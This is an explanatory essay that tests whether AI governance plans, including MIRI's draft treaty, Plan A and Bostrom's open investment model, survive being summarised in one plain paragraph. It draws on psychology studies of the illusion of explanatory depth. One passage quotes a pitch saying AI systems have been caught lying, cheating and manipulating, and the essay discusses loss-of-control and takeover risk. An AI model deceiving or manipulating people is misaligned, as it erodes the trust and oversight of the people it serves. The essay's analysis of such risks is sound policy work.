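# Can a plan for the AI era be judged by whether it can be explained in one plain paragraph?

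## What does the one-paragraph test ask of an AI plan?

The one-paragraph test is a way to judge proposals for how the world should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A plan passes if someone can explain it to ordinary readers in one short paragraph without jargon.

Here is an invented plan that passes the test. The ten countries with the most AI data centres sign a treaty. Each admits inspectors from the other nine. All ten ban training any system more powerful than today's best until a panel of scientists they all trust agrees that today's best is safe. A country that cheats gets no new chips from the others. After half a minute, a reader who has never thought about AI can say who has to do what and what happens to a country that cheats.

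Suppose a plan requires developers to sort their systems into five risk tiers, each with its own duties. The duties change with the pace of technical progress, and a standing committee decides which of four official forecasts of that pace is coming true, under voting rules that differ by tier. This plan fails the test because describing its structure already takes a paragraph, and developers still couldn't tell from that paragraph what they must do. The full list of duties would run to pages. It may still be a better plan than the ten-country treaty, which is easier to explain but too blunt if the dangers really do differ by tier and by forecast.

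### Why people write whole plans

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but the leading AI companies are moving toward it. According to *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, the companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling other people. MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds AI that surpasses the human level this decade.

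The worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay on preparing for systems much smarter than people, points out in passing that nobody yet has a great plan for aligning them. Even an aligned system could serve a terrorist or a dictator. BlueDot's *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a checklist from an organisation that trains people in AI safety, therefore says that solving alignment is not sufficient, and that a plan should probably cover misuse and authoritarianism as well as loss of control.

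One of the most detailed attempts to plan for the whole AI era is Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) for a US–China deal that would delay superintelligence to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, says it was written because most suggestions amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less or reacting as things come up, and nobody can regulate or react well without knowing what they are aiming for. MIRI wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* because people including members of the US House and Senate had asked which concrete proposals would help.

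Many people think superintelligence is not coming any time soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, ranks this claim as the strongest and loudest objection to Plan A, and agrees that anyone who believes it should oppose plans of this kind. The one-paragraph test cannot settle that disagreement, because at best it bears on how well people can understand a plan, not on whether the danger is real.

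### What counts as a plan

BlueDot defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?" BlueDot thinks most of what people call AI safety plans don't meet this definition. This matters for the one-paragraph test because things that aren't plans are easy to explain briefly.

A warning alone can't pass the one-paragraph test, because it contains no plan to explain. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, calls it a very good sentence and notes that its signers were not asking for any particular law or action.

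A goal goes further because it names an outcome. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement whose signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The signers do not say who would enforce the prohibition or how anyone would check compliance. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", given the global power needed to stop everyone. Max Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before defining "child" or "labour". His reply is a good defence of goals, but it does not turn a goal into a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and later co-wrote Plan A, granted that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

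The statement proper is thirty words long and gives no method, so two informed readers disagreed about what it would stop. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, read it as a "Stop AI" letter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

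"Slow down" and "beat China" are slogans that a listener can support without learning what anyone would do next. Longer sentences can be just as empty. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* is a post about the plans of companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board). It gives the example of a company that intends to work out how to build AGI and expects things to go well because it will be especially careful once it has one. Any reader can follow that plan, but it contains no concrete actions.

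### What a short explanation might show

A plan can pass the one-paragraph test and still be wrong, so passing doesn't prove that its author understands it. The test is still useful, because people who cannot explain their idea simply often turn out not to have one, and a plain paragraph leaves little room to hide a missing step behind terminology. But an AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists fixes that newcomers to alignment tend to propose and reports that no simple strategy has withstood criticism. The first fix on its list is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are short enough to fit in one plain paragraph.

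Writing the paragraph doesn't show that readers understand the plan. Somebody has to ask them to predict what the full plan would do in the cases that matter. If the paragraph lets them do so, it is a faithful summary. The paragraph on the ten-country treaty may not be, because it doesn't say what happens when an eleventh country builds an enormous data centre. If the full treaty has twelve pages on that point, readers of the paragraph have understood something simpler than the treaty.

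Some people value short explanations because they care about consent. A plan for superintelligence would change how everyone lives, so perhaps everyone should be able to follow it before accepting it. On this view, nobody has the right to carry out a plan that no voter could follow. Making the plan understandable wouldn't be enough to give anyone that right, because people can understand a plan and still reject it. People also need to know its drawbacks and why its backers want it, and a paragraph that covers who does what may have no room for either.

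Coordination adds another requirement. Nearly every feasible plan needs several people to act, as BlueDot observes, so each of them has to understand their own part and expect that the others have understood the same plan. Two governments could meet this requirement with a three-hundred-page treaty that their negotiators know by heart and no voter has read, but a mass movement could not. The treaty would coordinate the two governments very well but give the public nothing it could meaningfully consent to, and a single pass-or-fail verdict would hide that difference.

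### How much a failure should cost

People who favour short explanations can still disagree about how much weight to give them. Suppose experts give a complicated plan a 60 per cent chance of working and a plain one 40 per cent, but the complicated plan fails the one-paragraph test.

Someone who uses the test as a filter rejects every plan that fails it, so they throw out the complicated plan without looking at the 60. Someone who treats plainness as a desideratum, a feature that counts in a plan's favour but can be outweighed, has to ask whether it is worth twenty points. It might be, if the experts forgot to allow for the difficulty of winning public support for a plan nobody can follow. If they did allow for it, adding points for plainness would count the same thing twice. Someone who uses the test as a tie-breaker picks the complicated plan, and would choose the plain one only if the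 two had scored the same.

Using the test as a filter needs by far the most defence. The user has to believe either that every plan worth having passes, or that good plans which fail are so rare, and so hard to tell from bad ones, that rejecting them is a smaller risk than letting bad plans through. Using the test as a desideratum requires only that plainness helps somewhat. Using it as a tie-breaker needs hardly any argument, but it will seldom decide anything, because serious plans for superintelligence differ in so many ways that they rarely tie.

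BlueDot treats clarity as desirable but not essential. Its checklist says a plan must be sufficient, consist of actions, be feasible and cover everything that needs doing. Clarity is among the "nice to haves", as is specificity, by which BlueDot means enough detail for people to judge whether and how to contribute. In a fixed number of words, clarity and specificity compete for space.

### Who asks for something like it

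Nobody seems to have published the one-paragraph test itself. It combines related demands, and the people who make those demands have not endorsed the whole test.

*KISS AI Safety*, a July 2026 online post named after the engineering motto "Keep It Simple, Stupid", urges people who work on AI safety to drop terms like "instrumental convergence" in public and offers a four-sentence pitch instead. The pitch is that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on machines smarter than people, that nobody understands how these machines work, that so far they have been caught lying, cheating and manipulating, and that if that continues, humanity will lose control of its future or die out. The evidence that the pitch works is the author's experience of trying it on people, including non-technical ones.

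To show that AI risk is comparatively easy to explain, the author challenges readers to explain the greenhouse effect in four sentences and predicts that they probably can't. A commenter promptly did, ending with an analogy to a sink whose half-blocked drain makes the water rise, so brevity depends partly on who is explaining. But the pitch and the sink analogy both describe a danger, and dangers are easier to explain briefly than remedies. A warning can follow one chain of causes to a bad outcome, while a plan has to bring in several parties who each have reasons to back out, put their moves in order and provide for the ones who cheat. The sink analogy, for example, doesn't cover what to do about coal. *Deadly by Default*, by a MIRI employee who writes as homosabiens, is also about the risk, and tries to lay out the case for concern in language a smart high-schooler could follow.

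ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, lists four requirements for a plan in *Designing the DIP*. The plan should be strategic, meaning that it would solve the entire problem if people carried it out. It should also be scalable, so that more people and money improve it, and democratic, so that it works through democratic institutions and strengthens them. Finally, it should be public. ControlAI considers a plan public if anyone can see it and its backers are honest about what they believe. It objects to people who discuss extinction among insiders but play it down in front of governments. This requirement differs from the one-paragraph test, since a thousand-page plan on an open website could meet it and a one-sentence plan that only insiders had seen would not.

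ControlAI gets closer to the test when it describes its own proposal, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade them to take a position. "This plan is simple, obvious even, and that is the point," ControlAI writes. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the DIP, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that a direct plan gives people fewer chances to get lost in rationalisations. He says the AI safety community has instead rewarded "too-clever-by-half plans" that let everyone avoid the awkward conversation with politicians.

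This is a serious argument for simplicity in a plan rather than in a warning, but it doesn't establish a rule for everybody's plans. The two steps are also short partly because the policies, which include a licensing system for advanced AI, are in separate documents. As evidence that directness works, Alfour reports that 112 UK lawmakers backed the campaign in little more than a year. One commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among them and found little sign that the issue mattered much to the handful they looked up. The number of supporters helps show whether a direct campaign attracts support, but not whether the policy would work.

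BlueDot comes closest to setting a length limit. One item on its checklist is whether a plan is posted publicly with a summary of "no more than a few hundred words" at the top. That allows several paragraphs, and the plan itself can be any length. Some writers on AI regulation ignore length altogether. The practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what an AI tool is doing in their world and foresee outcomes well enough to act. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers four questions that residents or journalists can put to any published AI plan without reading a statute, including where a person can complain and who can correct a decision. A plan could answer those two questions deep inside a long document.

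When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, it wrote that summaries "don't really do it justice" because the whole point was to work things out step by step. An admirer disagreed and wrote *A short summary of AI 2040*, arguing that the plan's length would keep away people who ought to read it.

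## What is lost when real AI plans are cut to a paragraph?

One way to test whether a summary represents a plan fairly is to write the summary and see what its readers would get wrong. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 suit this test because their lengths vary so much, from one sentence to a website with seventeen supplements. Each can be summarized in a plain paragraph of at most 100 words, but some of those paragraphs would badly mislead someone who had to vote on the full text.

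### One sentence and the treaty behind it

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is one sentence long, already shorter than a paragraph. Its signers want a prohibition on superintelligence that lasts until there is scientific consensus and public support. The sentence doesn't summarize a longer document, so a reader who knows it knows everything the signers agreed to. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute called it "short-and-sweet" in its newsletter.

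A reader still couldn't predict what the prohibition would do, such as whether it would let a company train a model somewhat better than today's best. Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks that if superintelligence is more than a few years away, as critics believe, no reasonable version would slow AI development much in those years. Dean Ball couldn't see how existing research could continue at all. He also said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence, because the "until proven safe" part was what worried him. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought that part was a concession to people like Ball.

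The answer also depends on what counts as superintelligence. The Statement's introductory note describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the Future of Life Institute's press release requires only "most". A system that outperformed everyone at science, programming and law but was very bad at managing people might meet the press release's definition but not the note's. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he doesn't think there is one standard definition.

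Even this sentence lost conditions when it was repeated. The opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) includes the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, so a reader who stopped there would think scientists alone could lift the prohibition. In the press release, Max Tegmark left out both conditions and said that experts "want to ban it". Further down the same page, Stuart Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense.

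Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into effect. All four authors work at MIRI. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present it as what the Statement's prohibition "could look like in practice". It is a shutdown plan, meaning a proposal to halt frontier AI development worldwide for years or until somebody shows that it is safe. A plain paragraph on it could run like this:

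> The United States and China lead a worldwide treaty against building AI far smarter than people. Members ban training AI with more than a set amount of computing power, and ban research that would make AI more powerful. They find the world's AI chips, move all but small groups of them into inspected buildings, and track new ones. People can keep using today's AI. If a country breaks the ban, members start with sanctions and, as a last resort, can bomb its data centres. The ban lasts until scientists know how to build such AI safely.

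The draft has fifteen articles and is about thirty pages long with its notes. A voter could do without much of the detail it adds, but several provisions would surprise someone who had read only the paragraph.

The "set amount of computing" is 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Scher and colleagues put this limit below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, though a reader would probably guess that it freezes AI at today's level. They count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. To train a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and both would have to approve the training in writing.

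The "small groups" of chips that escape inspection have at most the computing power of sixteen H100s, high-end Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose this limit partly because of how long a cheat with an undeclared cluster would need to reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴ operations. Running at half their top speed, sixteen H100s would perform 10²² operations in about a week but need about two years to perform 10²⁴.

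That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a job that needs sixteen chips now would need fewer than six after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. The chip limit would soon be worthless without the ban on research. Someone who read the paragraph and liked the chip limit but not the research ban might reasonably ask for a treaty with only the limit, and they couldn't learn from the paragraph that the limit wouldn't last.

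The research ban is also broader than it sounds. Members may not fund, publish or teach the banned research, and the ban can cover the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview people who used to work in the field and track where they work now. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

The paragraph also leaves out who makes the decisions. An Executive Council runs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips or have them disabled while inspectors watch. The paragraph does mention that members can bomb data centres, but a reader would probably assume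 that they decide to do so together. Under the draft, a single member with credible evidence may act alone, even against a country that never signed. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

A reader in Brazil who approved of the paragraph might well reject the treaty on learning this.

The paragraph's last sentence also makes the draft treaty sound tidier than it is. None of the fifteen articles contains a test for when scientists know enough. The accompanying paper suggests some possible conditions, including an alignment field with years of success behind it, but leaves the details open. The articles also don't include the Statement's demand for strong public support, and the Council can amend the treaty whenever its members agree.

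Even the thirty-page plan is partly a summary. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes still to be written, and they ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses.

### Plan A has a paragraph too

The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a reputation for being impossible to summarise, but it fits in the same space:

> The United States and China agree to stop racing to build AI smarter than people. They track nearly all the world's AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. AI companies publish all their research. Governments raise the limit on AI capability step by step, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make smarter AI safe. Each side keeps the means to destroy the other's AI computers if the deal collapses. Around 2040, once they trust the AI, they let it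 become superintelligent.

This is a controlled takeoff, a proposal to continue frontier AI development slowly under international supervision. The sentence about destroying computers plainly describes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

People who find Plan A too complicated often have a shutdown in mind as the simple alternative. The AI Futures Project lists a full shutdown among the options and calls it Plan S. Mowshowitz describes it as "Shut It All Down, which is what it sounds like". The MIRI researchers' treaty sets out a shutdown in detail, and it needs a deal between the same two rivals as Plan A, a census of the same chips, and inspectors in the same data centres and chip factories. Comparing the words "shut it all down" with Plan A's seventeen supplements sets a summary against a full plan. Both plans would pass the one-paragraph test as summaries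 and fail it as full texts.

The shutdown plan is still simpler in some ways. A treaty that stops AI progress doesn't need a schedule for raising the permitted level of AI, or rules for an economy that AI has made many times larger. But the plan is also simpler partly because it puts off the hard part. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, the last of which is the safe introduction of superintelligence. They describe that stage in one sentence, in which the world puts its solutions into practice and keeps its safety mechanisms going. Much of Plan A is about that stage.

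The Plan A paragraph also has big gaps, including the reasons for its hurry. Scott Alexander's introduction on Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not pausing for fifty years. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and by his reckoning the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners also expect inspectors to find only 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a country which hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build something decisive with them, so the deal has to achieve its aim before then. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a few scattered computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI. A reader who thinks these estimates are wrong should want a different timetable, but the paragraph gives the timetable without the estimates behind it.

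It also leaves out what life would be like. In the scenario, every American gets a yearly payment that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, because AI makes the economy grow so fast. The most startling omission is the ending, in which governments give the final say over things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they have come to trust, before anyone builds superintelligence. Readers wouldn't expect that from the phrase "Once they trust the AI". The president still makes everyday policy, but if someone seizes power and orders a launch, the AI refuses.

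Finally, the paragraph leaves out an assumption. Alexander explains that the writers had the United States make only good choices in this story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Without that context, a reader could easily mistake the paragraph for a forecast.

### What readers made of Plan A

Few people would ever see even 100 words about Plan A. Axios reduced its advice to the three words "slow everything down". Mowshowitz concedes that this isn't technically wrong but complains that it invites an obvious misreading. The plan is slow only compared with its authors' forecast that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. The 2030s in Plan A are extremely fast by ordinary standards, and Alexander says its supporters imagine their slow world moving much faster than their opponents imagine a fast one. He would expect a cure for cancer by 2035. Anyone who had read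 only Axios's three words would badly mispredict economic growth under the plan.

Mowshowitz also guessed which five points most people would discuss: slowing down, a deal with China, monitoring of computing power, mutually assured compute destruction, and everything still happening very quickly. His list leaves out the demand that companies publish their research, although he calls it a key focus of the plan. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, names verification (checking that everyone keeps the deal) and very strong transparency as its core. A reader with only the five points might picture governments guarding a few secret laboratories, nearly the opposite of what the authors want. Some people would like the plan better if they knew about its push for openness. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with all of it, said he loved the push for transparency and for spreading the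 technology widely.

Informed people made the same kind of mistake. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, asked whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that this wasn't what it proposed and asked whether Tabarrok had read it. The plan is to scale quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pause only then. Tabarrok answered that its number one recommendation was "Buy Time".

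Tabarrok had the order of events wrong, but a better summary might not have changed his mind. He mainly objected that people shouldn't give up property rights and hand power to new institutions without a very clear picture of the risks and the solutions. That objection applies to the full plan as well as the summary.

The details mattered a great deal to others, but swayed them in different ways. Ramez Naam listed the proposals' restrictions one by one and concluded that they were "profoundly authoritarian", though he thought the authors intended the opposite. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed that the plan favours open research and that compute destruction would let any of a handful of powers shut down AI for everyone, including themselves, but would not let them cut off only the people they disliked. He counted both as improvements, though he remained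 unsure whether superintelligence is coming at all. A fuller summary of Plan A would therefore leave readers better informed, but not necessarily more supportive.

The date in the title is also a problem. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, advised removing all the dates because readers would fix on 2040 and miss the details. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought critics would have mocked a scenario without dates, and that people who stop at the headline were never going to engage anyway. But 2040 is one of the less firm parts of the plan. Alexander says superintelligence follows so soon after the handover of power mainly for the sake of the story. If the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long.

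The AI Futures Project warns that summaries don't do Plan A justice. That is true of the plan's reasoning, but less so of its proposals. The project's website opens with one sentence that covers the delay to 2040, public research, dozens of companies catching up with the leaders, and mutual destruction of computers. That sentence keeps far more of the plan than Axios did. According to Timewell, which published an explainer for business executives, the team followed up with a one-page policy summary in September 2026.

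### A plan that is mostly about ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes a different approach from the treaty writers. He is mainly interested in who owns the companies that build powerful AI:

> Private companies build AI as capable as people, and investors all over the world, including foreign governments, can buy shares in them. Governments set safety rules and can stop dangerous products, but they promise not to take over the companies or tax away their profits. Since many powerful people and countries own a stake, they have less reason to race or to seize the technology, and more of the world shares in the gains.

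Bostrom thinks the present situation is already close to this scheme, though a reader might take it for a radical one. He also thinks the scheme's most important use may be as a reason to resist changes such as nationalisation.

The word "companies" in the paragraph hides the fact that he leaves open whether there would be several companies or only one. In his example with a single American firm, the government might restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and agree not to enforce competition law while the firm buys them up. None of that would apply with several firms. Many people who would welcome wide share ownership would object to a monopoly that the state had helped to create, and they can't tell from the paragraph whether the plan would involve one.

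Owning a share wouldn't guarantee much of a say, either. Bostrom sketches three kinds of share, carrying one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone might be able to buy the first kind, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold the others. The thousand-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and says votes should ideally be spread widely too.

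The paragraph also leaves out Bostrom's best argument about fairness, which is that by one measure, selling shares would spread ownership more equally than a national project, even though public ownership sounds fairer. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that the world's share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own all of it, which gives 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. The share-ownership figure is a rough estimate, and the comparison assumes that stakes in AI companies would be spread about as widely as shares are now. Still, the argument could change the mind of a reader who had rejected the plan as a gift to the rich.

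Some of what a reader would want to know isn't even in the full text. Bostrom calls ownership only half of the picture. The other half is the rules governments impose on AI, including safety standards, and he says their details are outside the paper's scope. So even a summary long enough to explain the voting shares couldn't explain how anyone would decide that an AI was too dangerous to release.

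### The conditions go missing

Caleb Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* shows what a paragraph loses. It describes each plan in about 160 words, as a short story in which the plan has already worked. After each story, it lists the circumstances in which the plan could work.

In "dominance", the United States gets far ahead in AI and uses its lead to make the technology safe. In "relinquishment", governments and companies agree to a temporary halt. "Immunization" means building defences against AI-enabled attacks faster than anyone can mount the attacks. In "standardization", an international body inspects everyone's AI projects, much as inspectors check nuclear sites today. In "coproduction", several powers build advanced AI together.

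The stories are equally convincing and all end well, so a reader could choose between them only by taste. The lists of conditions show how the plans differ. Dominance requires the leading country to have a large lead, unless its AI is easy to control or progress is so fast that a small lead quickly becomes a big one. Standardization requires that no single uncooperative country has a large lead. The same fact about the world can therefore help one plan and defeat another, and someone who reads only the stories won't know to ask about it.

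Some plans work only if AI advances neither too slowly nor too fast. Parikh thinks a halt requires AI to advance slowly enough for society to react before a catastrophe but fast enough that people notice the danger instead of getting used to it. Coproduction needs progress fast enough to keep the partners ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that one partner could use the shared AI to take over the project. The stories leave out these limits because in them AI has already advanced at the right speed. In the immunization story, for example, society has "developed sufficient resilience" by the time AI becomes very powerful, which is the main assumption a reader ought to doubt.

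Parikh separated the conditions from the stories on purpose, so his essay doesn't prove that every short account will drop them, and authors can keep them if they try. In their paper's abstract, the MIRI researchers warn that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective, and Bostrom writes in his that his model looks best if powerful AI is coming soon. But both abstracts are for specialists, and other people soon dropped the conditions when they retold the proposals for a wider public. Bloomberg's opening omitted one of the two conditions in a thirty-word statement, and Axios left out the forecast that gives "slow" its meaning in Plan A.

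Actions are easier to write about, and more pleasant to read about, than the conditions that must hold first. A person with only 100 words will therefore usually describe the action and leave out the conditions. The reader then knows what the planners want to do but not when it would be a mistake, and so can't tell whether new facts should change their mind.

| Plan | What the paragraph keeps | What it loses | Would the loss change a reader's verdict? |
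|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Everything the signers agreed to | Nothing from the text, which never settled what counts as superintelligence or who would enforce the ban | Impossible to say, since the signers haven't chosen a version |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | The two bans, the search for chips, the possible use of force | A limit below 2025's leading models; the chip limit's dependence on the research ban; control by two countries; one member's right to attack alone | Probably, for readers outside the United States and China and for AI researchers |
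| Plan A | The deal, inspections, open research, the pause, the threat to destroy computers | The reasons for the timetable, the enormous economic growth, AI's final say over nuclear weapons, the assumption that America chooses well | Yes for many, but some would like the plan more and others less |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Private companies, worldwide shareholders, the promise not to seize them | The choice between one company and several, the unequal votes, the comparison with nationalisation | Probably, for readers who worry about monopoly or fairness |
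| Parikh's five plans | A story in which each plan succeeds | The circumstances each plan needs | Yes, because those circumstances decide which plan could work |

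## Does following a short explanation mean understanding the plan?

Much of the one-paragraph test's appeal comes from the common idea that if you can't explain something simply, you don't understand it. On this view, an author who can't fit a plan into a paragraph is probably confused, and a reader who finds the paragraph easy now knows what the plan is. Psychology experiments give authors a good reason to explain their plans, but they also give readers a reason to distrust the feeling of having understood one.

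### What authors find out by explaining

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated all 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, tried a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores. Many expressed "genuine surprise and new humility", according to Discover's *The Brain Has a Blind Spot for 'Unknown Unknowns'*. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have found it in experts as well as novices.

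People overrated their understanding less for film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta than for mechanisms such as zips. A plan for AI looks much like a procedure, in which governments sign, inspectors count the chips, and companies publish their research. An author can be right to feel sure of the order of these steps. But the author is more likely to be overconfident in believing that they would lead to safety, because that is a belief about a mechanism, one that involves rival governments.

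None of this supports a limit of one paragraph. In the usual version of the experiment, people explain a device in as much detail as they can, and they struggle with the detail. A length limit could even protect the illusion, because it gives authors an excuse to skip a step they haven't worked out, even if plain words stop them from hiding the gap behind jargon. In a one-paragraph plan, an author could write "Inspectors make sure nobody cheats" without explaining how the inspectors would find a data centre inside a mountain, which a two-page plan would have to cover.

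A loss of confidence doesn't prove that an author has found a gap, either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants. People rated how well they understood several things, explained one of them, and then rated them all again. Those who had tried to explain a zip also said they knew less about how snow forms. In the second and third experiments, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment. So part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, and part seems to be a general loss of confidence. A missing step on the page is better evidence of a gap, because a colleague can check it.

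### Understanding a plan without being able to explain it simply

The participants who couldn't explain how a zip works knew less than they thought. But someone who can't explain a plan simply may still understand it as well as they think they do.

The first section described a plan with five risk tiers and a committee that chooses between four forecasts. Its author might be able to recite every duty in every tier and still fail the one-paragraph test, because an accurate account of the plan is long. Someone who had never thought the tiers through would also fail. A single paragraph can't distinguish these two people, but ten pages from each of them soon would.

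People can use a mechanism well without a full account of how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that people can ride a bicycle, or spot that its chain has come loose, without completely understanding it. They cite an experiment in which most people, including many experts, couldn't correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain.

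Keil later wrote in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, but that scientists may not be so different, and science still works. He thinks it works because scientists learn to use what others understand. A treaty on AI needs people who know about chip factories and people who know about voting rules, and perhaps none of them could explain all of it. If the test required every author to explain the whole plan, it would reject plans that a team understands well as a group.

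Teams have their own version of the illusion, though. Zemla and Corral report that people believe they understand something better after hearing that scientists understand it. The chip expert may assume that the lawyers have worked out what happens when a country leaves the treaty, while the lawyers assume that the chip expert has made leaving pointless. A fairer test for a large plan therefore seems to be whether somebody can explain each part at length, rather than whether everybody can explain the whole plan briefly.

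### From zips to policies

Policies are much closer to AI plans than zips are. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 US residents how well they understood six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After each participant explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The drop was real but small, and the results from Meyers and colleagues suggest that some of it might have happened anyway.

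Fernbach and colleagues also found that explaining made people's views more moderate. They measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale of support, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

In a second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, some participants explained how a policy would work, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. The explainers lost more confidence in their understanding, and only they became more moderate in their positions. A third experiment offered people a 20-cent bonus to keep or give to a campaign group. Among those who started with the strongest views, the explainers were less likely to give it away than the people who listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues think listing reasons had less effect because a reason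 can rest on a value or on hearsay, which takes little knowledge.

The moderating effect has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no more moderate. FORRT's public record of replications lists a second failure to replicate *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. According to FORRT, people in that study took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

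The evidence therefore looks fairly solid that explaining a plan makes people less confident that they understand it, but weaker that it moderates their support. An author may write out how a plan would work, admit to knowing less than they thought, and still back it as firmly as before. Writing out the mechanism is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but it doesn't reliably make authors abandon a plan with gaps.

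### What an easy text does to readers

Readers of a short explanation, unlike its author, don't have to explain the plan themselves, so nothing forces them to notice what they can't explain.

In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster studied how people respond to simplified accounts of science. They recruited 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and a range of educational backgrounds, as Alex Fradera reports in the British Psychological Society's digest. The participants read some articles written for lay readers and others written for experts. After the easy articles, they trusted their own judgment more and were less keen to consult someone who knew more, even though those articles gave limited information, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*. Scharrer and colleagues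 suggest that a simplified account can make readers feel they already have "a fairly complete picture of the issue".

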